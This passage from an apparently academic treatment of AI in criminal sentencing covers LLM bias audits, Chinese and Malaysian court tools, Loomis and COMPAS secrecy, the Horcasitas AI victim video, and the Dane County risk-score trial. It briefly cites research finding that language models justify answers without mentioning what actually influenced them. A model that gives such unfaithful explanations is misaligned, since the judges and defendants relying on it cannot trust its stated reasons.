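Researchers can test a model for bias without knowing the right sentence by changing one irrelevant fact in a case and checking whether the model proposes a different term. Hu, Xue and colleagues did this with 1,100 Chinese judgments in *LLMs on Trial* (2025). They varied 65 characteristics, from the defendant's ethnicity to whether the court broadcast the trial online, and tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions. They left out cases where the characteristic is legally relevant, as the defendant's occupation is in a bribery case.

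All the models showed serious unfairness. Bias was strongest for demographic characteristics, and models whose predictions were closer to the real sentences tended to be more biased, possibly because a model that copies judges closely also copies their prejudices. Size and release date made no significant difference, so a court should not assume that a newer model is fairer.

Hu and colleagues also show why checking average errors for each group is not enough. Suppose judges gave men and women 150 months each for the same crime, and a model proposed 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model would be wrong by 50 months for both groups, so an audit that compared only the size of the errors would show no difference between men and women.

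*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested the halo effect, in which an impressive trait influences an unrelated judgment. One test described someone who had stolen from patients and changed only whether the thief was a receptionist or a doctor. Liu averaged up to ten usable answers from each model, except Claude Sonnet 4, which gave none. All the models in the test now have successors.

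| Model | Receptionist, months | Doctor, months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant | 37 | 39 | +2 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 41 | 40 | −1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 25 | 38 | +13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 44 | −3 |
| People in earlier research | not given | not given | +8 |

The defendant's job influenced three of the four models less than it influenced people. But a longer sentence for the doctor isn't necessarily a bias, because many courts punish the abuse of a position of trust more severely. The disagreement between models is a larger problem. DeepSeek would give the receptionist about two years and Gemini almost four, a bigger difference than the defendant's job made with any model.

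In another test, an expert witness from either Yale or Ohio State testified about a defendant's mental state, and the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10. Changing the university moved the models' average rating by at most 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 points for people. But ratings ranged from 3 to 9 between runs, so the average can look fair even though a defendant whose court runs the model once could get a high or low rating by chance.

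Liu also tested whether models rate people's character more highly after someone has wronged them. In a story about a student whose classmate broke her iPad, models' ratings of the student rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the model, while people's ratings rose by 0.5. The models did not propose sentences in this test, but a model that overrates a victim's character might punish the offender more.

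### Why consistent sentences can all be wrong

Consistency is only one part of accuracy. If we knew the right sentence, we could measure the error like this:

average squared error = (average sentence − right sentence)² + spread²

The first part is bias, which here means being too harsh or too lenient overall. The second is the variation around the average, measured as a standard deviation. The equation has no third part because distances above and below an average cancel out.

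Suppose the right sentence is 60 months. Judges' sentences average 60 months with a standard deviation of 18, so their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 18 months. A model's proposed sentences average 72 months with a standard deviation of 4, so its typical error is √(12² + 4²), or about 12.6 months. The model is more accurate by this measure, but its sentences are a year too long on average. Following its proposals would add 100 years of undeserved prison time for every 100 people sentenced.

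Some defendants would have reason to prefer the judges, and others the model. If the sentences follow bell curves, the judges give more than 84 months to about 9% of defendants, while the model proposes that much for about 0.1%. But the judges give half of defendants 60 months or less, and the model proposes a sentence that short for almost none.

Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the right sentence, so they use the judges' average as a benchmark. They argue that a model which comes closer to that average than the judges do is also closer to any plausible right sentence, but this does not follow. If the right term in our example were 48 months, the judges' typical error would be 21.6 months and the model's 24.3. The judges would do better whenever the right term was below about 53 months.

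The benchmark is also easy to beat when judges disagree widely. With the spreads in our example, a model could be too harsh or too lenient by as much as 17 months on average and still be closer to the judges' average than the judges were. Retired judges reading a short fictional case may disagree more than judges who have heard from the lawyers and expect an appeal, which would make the models look better than they are.

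An average of 123 judges is good evidence of what judges as a group think. If their sentences have a standard deviation of 18 months, chance would typically move the average by only about 1.6 months. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that most of the judges share. A model that matched federal judges' average for each racial group would preserve the racial gap in federal sentences. This supports the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* that an improvement needs a stated aim. The average is the right benchmark for telling a judge what her colleagues usually do, but anyone who uses it as the benchmark for a just sentence must first argue that the average is just.

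### Systems in use and planned

China has gone furthest in putting such tools into courts. Shanghai's "206" system compares a new case with past judgments on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment and whether the victim has forgiven him, and recommends a sentence. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports that prosecutors may show its prediction to a defendant while negotiating a guilty plea. In its data from Shanghai's prosecution service, cases took 23% less time with the system, and judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences prosecutors recommended with its help, compared with 65.6% of those recommended without it.

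The time saved is useful if the cases were comparable. The higher acceptance rate is weak evidence of better sentences, because a system trained on judges' past decisions should predict well what judges will accept. Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors found it very hard to depart from a number once they had seen it.

Some Chinese courts have used similar-case tools to supervise judges as well as advise them. The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning", used mainly to monitor criminal sentences, that alerted a judge's superiors when a judgment differed greatly from those in similar cases. Such a warning could expose corruption or carelessness, but it could also discourage a judge from departing from the usual sentence for a good reason that the database does not record.

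These systems are now part of ordinary court work. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe widespread adoption of tools that find similar cases and draft judgments. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that Chinese courts use 206 and similar platforms to propose sentencing ranges, while prosecutors use another tool, Xiao Baogong, for their recommendations. Official guidance leaves the decision to the judge. Wu and Lin wrote in January 2026 that 206 was due to cover every criminal case in Shanghai.

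Malaysia began using its tool in the states of Sabah and Sarawak in February 2020. At first it covered only drug possession and rape, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). Chee (2020) reported in *Sabah Court Passed Four Sentences With AI Assistance* that it drew on court records from 2014 to 2019. The judiciary announced a phased extension to lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia in July 2021. The judge enters facts such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the tool recommends a range. GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* also lists gender among the inputs. A defendant could reasonably ask why being single or foreign should affect his sentence for drug possession.

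The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) lists the tools as nationwide in scope as of July 2026, with no systematic training for the judges who use them. It describes three reported cases:

| Case | Offence | Tool's recommendation | Trial court's sentence | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis* (2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced without explanation |
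| *Kheung* (2021) | Causing hurt | Fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit | None reported |
| *Sukerdi* (2025) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

Judges in two of these cases rejected the recommendation, so they do not treat it as binding. But three cases are too few to show how often other judges follow it. The tool also recommended the same term in both drug cases, although one defendant had seven times as much of the drug. Other facts may explain this, but the reported details do not include them.

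South Korea plans to use AI to support sentencing but, as far as public reports show, its courts have no sentencing tool yet. In August 2025 an advisory committee recommended gradually introducing AI support for criminal trials and sentencing, according to MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025). The Supreme Court adopted its Judicial AI Roadmap that December, and the roadmap's tasks include improving sentencing and assessing reoffending risk. In February 2026 the courts began piloting a generative AI system, but it helps judges and staff find and review legal materials, according to Financial News' *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System* (2026).

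That delay leaves time for research that Korea lacks. Oh and Sungsoo Choi (2026) reviewed Korean work on predicting judgments and found no study that an engineer and a legal scholar had written together. None of the legal studies had evaluated a Korean model. Oh and Choi propose that the courts first try simple models whose reasoning a lawyer can follow, and that these models predict guilt, the applicable law and the sentence separately. Separate predictions would help a court find mistakes. If a system chooses the wrong offence and proposes the usual term for it, the term may look reasonable to anyone who doesn't see the offence it was based on.

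### When every court uses one model

Judges make different mistakes, so comparing their decisions can reveal some of those mistakes. A lawyer whose client received seven years can point to a similar case in which another judge gave four. If every court follows a model that proposes sentences a year too long, similar cases will all get the same excessive sentence, and the lawyer will have no shorter one to point to.

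Using several companies' models might not restore the variety. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from six companies 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, and compared the answers with those of 500 people. One question was how many weeks someone should wait for trial on a criminal charge. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied less, and they tended to favour the government and corporations. They were also closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated people. None of the questions asked for a sentence, and the models were told to answer without reasoning, so the same pattern may not appear in a full criminal case. But the government is a party to every criminal case, so a court should test whether a model favours the government before relying on it.

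Models can still disagree sharply about the same case, as they did about the receptionist's sentence. A court administrator who chose Gemini over DeepSeek would have added 22 months to it, far more than the 5.3 months that Yang found a harsher-than-average federal judge adds. A supplier's update could also change sentences across a country overnight. The court should therefore keep using one version and rerun a standard set of cases on any new version before adopting it.

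A national tool can also spread one region's habits. Malaysia's recommendations for the peninsula were based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, so a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur would see recommendations that might not reflect how judges in her own city had sentenced. Once judges begin to follow a tool, its recommendations also influence the sentences that developers use to train the next version. The tool will then match judges' decisions more closely even if the sentences are no better. To keep an independent comparison, a court system could have some judges sentence without the tool and exclude their decisions from its training data.

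## Letting the defendant see and challenge what the system says

Tests on thousands of past cases show how often a system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the person being sentenced. The defendant may be the first to notice an error, because he knows whether he committed the burglary on his record. American courts recognized this about pre-sentence reports long before they had risk scores. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on information that the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. Wisconsin's court of appeals extended the principle to lesser sentences in *State v. Skaff* (1989), reasoning that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct his own report. Software makes errors harder to challenge, because a defendant can check every fact on the form and still not know how the program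 turned those facts into a score.

### What a defendant needs

| What the defendant needs | A mistake it could catch |
|---|---|
| Notice that the court is using a system | The judge has seen a score that the defence never knew about |
| The recorded facts about him | Another man's conviction is on his record |
| The formula, or an accurate account of it | The program counts the same conviction twice |
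| The validation results | The tool overstates risk for people like him, or nobody has tested it on them |
| Time | An appeal court overturned one of his convictions, but the old file takes three weeks to find |
| An expert | The score predicts any new arrest, and the prosecutor presents it as a risk of violence |

One wrong entry in a defendant's record can change his risk category. The invented scoring model used earlier gave 2 points for being under 25 and 3 for having three or more past convictions. Suppose a 22-year-old has two convictions. His odds of reoffending are 1/9 × 1.8 = 0.2, so his risk is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%, and he scores 2 points. A clerk then adds a shoplifting conviction that belongs to someone with the same name. His odds triple to 0.6, his risk rises to about 38%, and he scores 5. If the court treats 4 points or more as high risk, the error moves him from low risk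 to high.

The same mistake would not affect a man who really had four convictions, because he would already have the 3 points. A lawyer who knew the formula would therefore know which entries to check first. Without it, she would have to check the whole record or guess.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record who was refused parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He had little way to find out how the program had produced the score.

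Expert testimony can change a sentence. Angwin and colleagues describe the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence agreed on a year in the county jail, but the judge saw his COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Zilly's lawyer called Tim Brennan, one of the tool's creators, who testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge cut the prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that term without the scores.

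Few defendants can call the tool's inventor as a witness. A state could instead pay one independent expert to answer defence lawyers' questions about its tool, which would cost much less than hiring a new expert for every case.

These rights also matter when the judge never sees the score. Under the example specification for a diversion tool, the court receives no score for people who miss the cut-off. Those people still need to see their scores, because a wrong entry may be the only reason they are facing prison.

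### State v. Loomis

The leading American case on secret scores began in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them.

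According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial risk, reoffending of any kind and violent reoffending. The corrections department had added a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible 17 and a half years.

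Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

On appeal, Loomis argued that using the assessment violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He could not check the assessment's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret. He also argued that it judged him as a member of a group and took his sex into account. In July 2016 the state's supreme court rejected all these arguments.

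On secrecy, the justices pointed out that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, including one that gave him 12 previous arrests, and argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. Checking the answers would let a defendant find the stray shoplifting conviction in the example above, but not a formula that gave arrests too much weight. Loomis could have confirmed all 12 arrests and still not known whether the twelfth affected his score.

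The justices agreed that a sentence decided by a score might deny a defendant individualized justice. The corrections department explained in its guidance that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision, would score as a medium or high risk for violence even if he had never committed a violent offence. But the justices thought a score could give a judge useful information if she weighed it with the other factors in the case and was willing to disagree with it. The department expected its staff to disagree with about 10% of scores.

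The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis argued that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers said that it assessed everyone the same way and then compared men with other men. Adding points for being male would raise a man's score, but comparing him only with other men, who tend to have longer records, would probably lower it. The court approved the use of sex without deciding which account was true. It reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. He had not made an equal protection claim, which would have challenged the different treatment of men and women more directly.

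The ruling lets judges consider COMPAS when they look for low-risk people to divert from prison, ask whether someone would be safe under supervision in the community, or set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must list these limits, along with five warnings:

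- The company has refused to disclose how it weights the facts or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and any such tool needs regular rechecking as populations change.
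- The developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider a score but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", since the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

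Loomis then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his case. The Court refused in June 2017, after the federal government advised it not to take the case. A refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision, so the Court left open whether a judge may base a sentence on a score with a secret formula.

### Whether the warnings help

At Loomis's sentencing, the judge had a written notice that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison, but still cited them when ruling out probation. The justices took the notice as evidence that the judge knew the scores' limits, but what happened is at least as good evidence that a judge can read a warning and not follow it.

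The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help decide whether a defendant can be supervised safely in the community, but not to decide whether to imprison him. For someone like Loomis these are almost the same question, because a judge who thinks supervision is unsafe will usually choose prison.

A standard warning cannot help a judge tell a right score from a wrong one. Suppose two men each score 8 out of 10, but one of them has another man's conviction on his record by mistake. Both reports carry the same five warnings, so the judge can only trust both scores less, without knowing how much less. If a defendant is Black, she can't tell from the warning about minority offenders whether to treat his 8 as a 7, a 5 or an 8. She can't work it out herself either, because the formula is secret, as another of the warnings states.

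A judge could do more with a warning that stated which way the scores err and by how much, such as how far they overstate the risk of Black men compared with white men. The PATTERN audit gave such figures for federal prisoners, but in 2016 Wisconsin had none of its own for COMPAS.

The warnings have some value because they give defence lawyers points to raise and put pressure on the state to test its tool. The requirement for independent reasons gives an appeal court something to review, but a judge can meet it after the fact by saying that the score made no difference. Loomis's judge said this, and the justices accepted it. Zilly's judge admitted that the scores had probably added six months to his sentence. If an appeal depends on such an admission, a defendant has a better chance of winning when the judge is candid.

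In *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argues that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights, and we think she is right about secrecy. The court let Loomis correct the facts that went into the formula, but gave him no real chance to challenge how the formula used them. Abrahamson's proposal to make judges explain why they trusted a tool would have helped, but judges can't explain a formula they have never seen.

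### Other rulings on scores

The Indiana Supreme Court had reached a similar compromise in *Malenchik v. State* (2010). It encouraged judges to use assessments when deciding how a defendant should serve a sentence, but not as a reason to lengthen or shorten it. In *State v. Samsa* (2015), Wisconsin's court of appeals approved using COMPAS as "merely one tool", though nobody had raised the due process questions that Loomis later did.

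In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas trial judge used an LSI-R assessment to set the terms of a man's probation but let him see only a summary of it. An appeals court held that this violated due process because he could not challenge answers he had not read. A year later, the Canadian Supreme Court's *Ewert* decision instead made the prison service responsible for checking its assessment tools.

A defendant can also lose the chance to object by waiting too long. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court declined to consider a due process challenge to a risk assessment because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing. A lawyer who first learns how a tool works while preparing the appeal may be too late to challenge it, so notice and time to examine the tool before sentencing are as important as access to its formula.

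### Trade secrets and readable models

Northpointe treats the COMPAS formula as a trade secret. The commercial argument for secrecy is that if every defendant could obtain the formula, rivals could copy it, and companies would have less reason to invest in better tools. Defendants who knew the formula's weights might also lie in their interviews. That concern is reasonable for questions about drug use or friends, but not for convictions, which staff can check against official records.

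A judge can reduce the commercial risk with a protective order that lets the defence's expert examine the formula but forbids her to share it. The defendant could then contest the score in his own case, but other researchers and the public still couldn't check a formula that influences thousands of sentences.

Rudin's reply is that courts can do without the secret. She describes a model that she and her colleagues built from the Broward County data, which was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for three kinds of people:

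- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences
- anyone with more than three past offences

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. A 30-year-old with four recorded offences can see that the prediction will change if he proves one of them is a mistake. A readable rule can still be unfair, but the people it affects can point to the unfair part, which here is that the model flags every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record.

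A study Abrahamson cited in *Loomis* had already found that a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid later did nearly as well with a model that used only two facts about each defendant. If a public formula predicts equally well, keeping the company's formula secret protects its sales but does not improve public safety. The company could still charge for software, training and support.

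The argument is weaker for systems that use more than a short list of facts. In New York, machine learning identified the riskiest defendants better than ordinary regression did, and an LLM that reads whole case files might eventually predict better than any formula a lawyer could follow. A court would then have to choose between accuracy and the defendant's ability to challenge the prediction. We would require the vendor to show, using local cases, that its secret tool beats the best readable one by enough to matter. The published evidence suggests that few vendors of the scores courts commonly use now could show this.

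### When an added explanation misleads

Some developers keep the complicated model and add a second program to explain its results. The defendant might read that he is high risk "mainly because of four past convictions". Rudin objects that the second program is a simpler model that imitates the original. It must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, the court could use it instead. If the two models agree on 900 of 1,000 defendants, the other 100 receive an explanation of a decision the system did not make.

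Even when both models give the same label, they may base it on different factors. Suppose a secret score adds points for unemployment in a county where most unemployed defendants are young. An explanation program with no data on employment could reproduce most of the labels by using age. A 22-year-old would read that he was flagged because of his age, which he cannot dispute, when the real cause was an out-of-date entry about his job. His lawyer might have found that entry if the explanation had not misdirected her.

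Rudin thinks something similar happened when ProPublica's reporters used a simple statistical model to work out what influenced the COMPAS scores. If COMPAS uses age in a more complicated way than their model allowed, some of the effect they attributed to race may have come from age.

An LLM will give reasons for a sentence it proposes, but those reasons may not be what produced the proposal. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. People also omit what influenced them, as the judges in the war crimes experiment did when they left sympathy out of their written reasons.

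One advantage of software over a judge is that a lawyer can run it again with a single fact changed. If deleting a disputed conviction lowers the proposed sentence by eight months, she learns how much that conviction added, which an explanation could not reliably tell her. The defence should therefore be able to use the same version of the system as the court. If the system is an LLM, she would need to run the case many times both with and without the change, because its answers can vary even when the facts stay the same.

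### State v. Horcasitas

In *State v. Horcasitas* (2026), the Arizona Court of Appeals considered a different kind of AI material. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021. A jury convicted him, but the verdicts were thrown out because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter in 2025.

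OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) reports that ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing hearing and that an AI video of him came last. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. The likeness introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" using his picture and voice profile. It thanked those who had spoken, then gave Horcasitas a message of forgiveness.

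Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI," called it genuine, and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, the longest term available because the prosecution had not alleged any aggravating facts. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

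On 30 September 2026, three appeal judges upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. The defence had not objected to the video at the hearing, so Horcasitas had to show fundamental error, a demanding standard. The state's lawyers argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. The video also matched something Pelkey had written, which his brother read out in court. The state and the victims added that the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from others shown at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

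The panel compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, an earlier Arizona case about the murder of a police officer. The photographs showed the officer's children at his grave, and the court in that case thought the images came close to being unfairly prejudicial (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*). But the children really had stood at the grave, whereas Pelkey had never said what the video showed him saying.

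### Why the disclosure was not enough

The disclaimer explained how the likeness was made, so nobody was tricked about the technology, but the video still presented Wales's words as her brother's. When a sister tells a judge that her brother would have forgiven his killer, the judge knows this is her opinion and can weigh it as such. That is much harder to keep in mind when the brother's own face and voice deliver the message. The panel wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief and the victim's own voice. The likeness had also called itself a true representation of who Pelkey was. The panel concluded that "no disclaimer could cure that error."

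According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Lang told the family that they had let Pelkey "speak from his heart as you saw it". He evidently understood that this was the family's view of Pelkey, but he also described the forgiveness as Pelkey's.

The ruling is more persuasive about the video's reliability than about whether it harmed Horcasitas. The video expressed forgiveness, which one might expect to shorten a sentence, and Lang remarked that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. But it may also have made Pelkey more sympathetic and his death seem a greater loss. The panel admitted that the record did not show exactly how the video affected the sentence, but had "no question it played a role". Wales told Gault that the judge had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, though Bot Mutiny notes that the excerpt in the opinion refers to it several times.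 Gary Marchant, a law professor quoted in the ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, thought in 2025 that the video's value outweighed its prejudicial effect.

### What the ruling means for other AI material

The ruling does not ban AI from sentencing hearings. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court allowed the video's genuine footage but objected to the sister's imagined statements appearing to come directly from the victim. The same objection would apply to a defence video in which a defendant's dead mother begged for mercy, or to an AI summary that quoted an apology the defendant never made. An AI voice reading a letter the victim really wrote is a harder case, because the words would be reliable but the emotion in the voice would be invented.

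Unlike a guess at what a dead man would have said, a risk score is based on recorded facts, and researchers can test it against what people later do. Even so, the decision is in tension with *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court relied on written warnings to stop judges from misreading a score. Labeling someone who has never been violent "high risk of violence" can also lead a judge to treat a fact about a group as a fact about that person. If a video could mislead a judge who knew it was artificial, courts should not assume that a paragraph of warnings will stop judges from misusing a score.

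Arizona's trial courts must follow the ruling unless a higher court changes it, and courts in other states may find it persuasive. Courts could avoid a similar appeal by requiring anyone who offers AI-generated material to hand it over well before the hearing, along with the original files and the name of the person who wrote the words. A lawyer who first sees an AI-generated video in court has only minutes to decide whether to object.

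Wales plans to read her script aloud at the new hearing. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." Lang is due to pass sentence again and will have to disregard the video, which he has said he loved.

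## Presenting a risk score to the judge

Once the defence has had a chance to correct a risk score, the judge has to decide how much to trust it. She may follow the score when other information should have stopped her, which psychologists call automation bias, or she may ignore it when it is right. Strong warnings may stop her from trusting a bad score, but they may also lead her to ignore a good one. A court therefore needs to know which mistake its judges are more likely to make before it chooses how to display a score.

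### Why an accurate score may not improve decisions

A judge usually has information that the program lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a defendant's remorse, which no database records. Judges also get tired, and they notice things that have little to do with risk, such as demeanour. An override, meaning a decision to depart from the system's recommendation, can improve on the score if the judge relies on something relevant that nobody recorded, but it makes the decision worse if she reacts to something irrelevant.

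Suppose a judge makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 700 right, while a risk score would get 750 right. They disagree in 300 cases, and the score is right in 175 of those and the judge in 125. If she always followed the score, she would get 750 right. If she changed her decision only when the score was right, she would get 875 right, more than either would alone. If she changed it only when the score was wrong, she would get 575 right. If she changed it in 60 cases, half of them wrongly, she would still get 700 right, even though the score is more accurate than she is.

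Even good advice does not help a judge who cannot act on it. A strong majority of the Virginia judges surveyed for *Judging Risk* said their areas lacked adequate alternatives to prison.

The clearest example of people following bad advice comes from outside the courts. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that immigration officers used to decide whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. It then recommended detention much more often, but officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone. The officers may have trusted the tool, or they may have taken the change as a sign of what their agency wanted. Judges are more independent, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the research on courts that judges rely too heavily on scores.

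### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on whether judges decide better with a risk score comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the first randomized trial of such a score in real criminal hearings. At these pretrial hearings, held soon after arrest, the judge chose between a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first.

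The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor checklist described earlier. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violence. A second formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even. In every case she had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence sometimes told her about the person's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal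 record.

Court officers called commissioners made the decisions. In its summary of the final results, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) does not give the number of commissioners and pools all of their decisions. The results therefore cannot show whether some commissioners used the score better than others.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those that the judge never saw:

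| Recommendation and decision | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and given | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail recommended and given | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail given | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Agreement is a poor measure of influence, because judges can agree with a risk score they have not seen. Judges without the PSA agreed with it 70% of the time, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly attribute the 70% figure to judges who had the PSA. The PSA also left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged, at 25% of cases without it and 26% with it.

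The researchers then asked whether judges with the PSA made fewer mistakes. One kind of mistake is to give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime. The other is to demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomization makes it possible to compare the groups, because both should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges with the PSA give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be demanding cash bail from fewer.

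In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, when the judge was not given the PSA, 22.4% of defendants received a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 52.4% received one and did not. When the judge was given the PSA, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Mistaken signature bonds therefore fell by 1.1 percentage points and needless cash bail by 0.7, for a total of about 1.7. This simple comparison has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method and also found no significant improvement. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit or harm.

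On its own, the PSA made more mistakes than the judges, including more needless demands for cash bail. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in 25%. The PSA may be harsher partly because of the second formula, which sets the point at which a score leads to cash bail. The county could have moved that point without changing the scores. An LLM put in the judge's place also did worse than the judges.

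Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final results. Danser and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in the final report, which covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They found that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% without it. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The researchers also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

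The researchers offer two likely explanations. First, the PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Second, cash bail seems to have changed few people's behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on one kind of bond but not on another. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented little crime by changing who paid bail.

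Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 2020 county staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody.

Not all of these findings apply to sentencing. Cash bail may have little effect on behaviour, but prison stops people from committing crimes outside it while they are held, so choosing better whom to imprison could prevent more crime than choosing better whom to charge bail. Judges also consider blame at sentencing, so a decision to override the score's recommendation may be sound even if it looks like a bad prediction. The finding most likely to apply is that judges often reach the recommended decision without help. They have even more information at sentencing than at a bail hearing, and a score calculated from facts already in the pre-sentence report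 may add little to what they know.

### Whose overrides beat the algorithm

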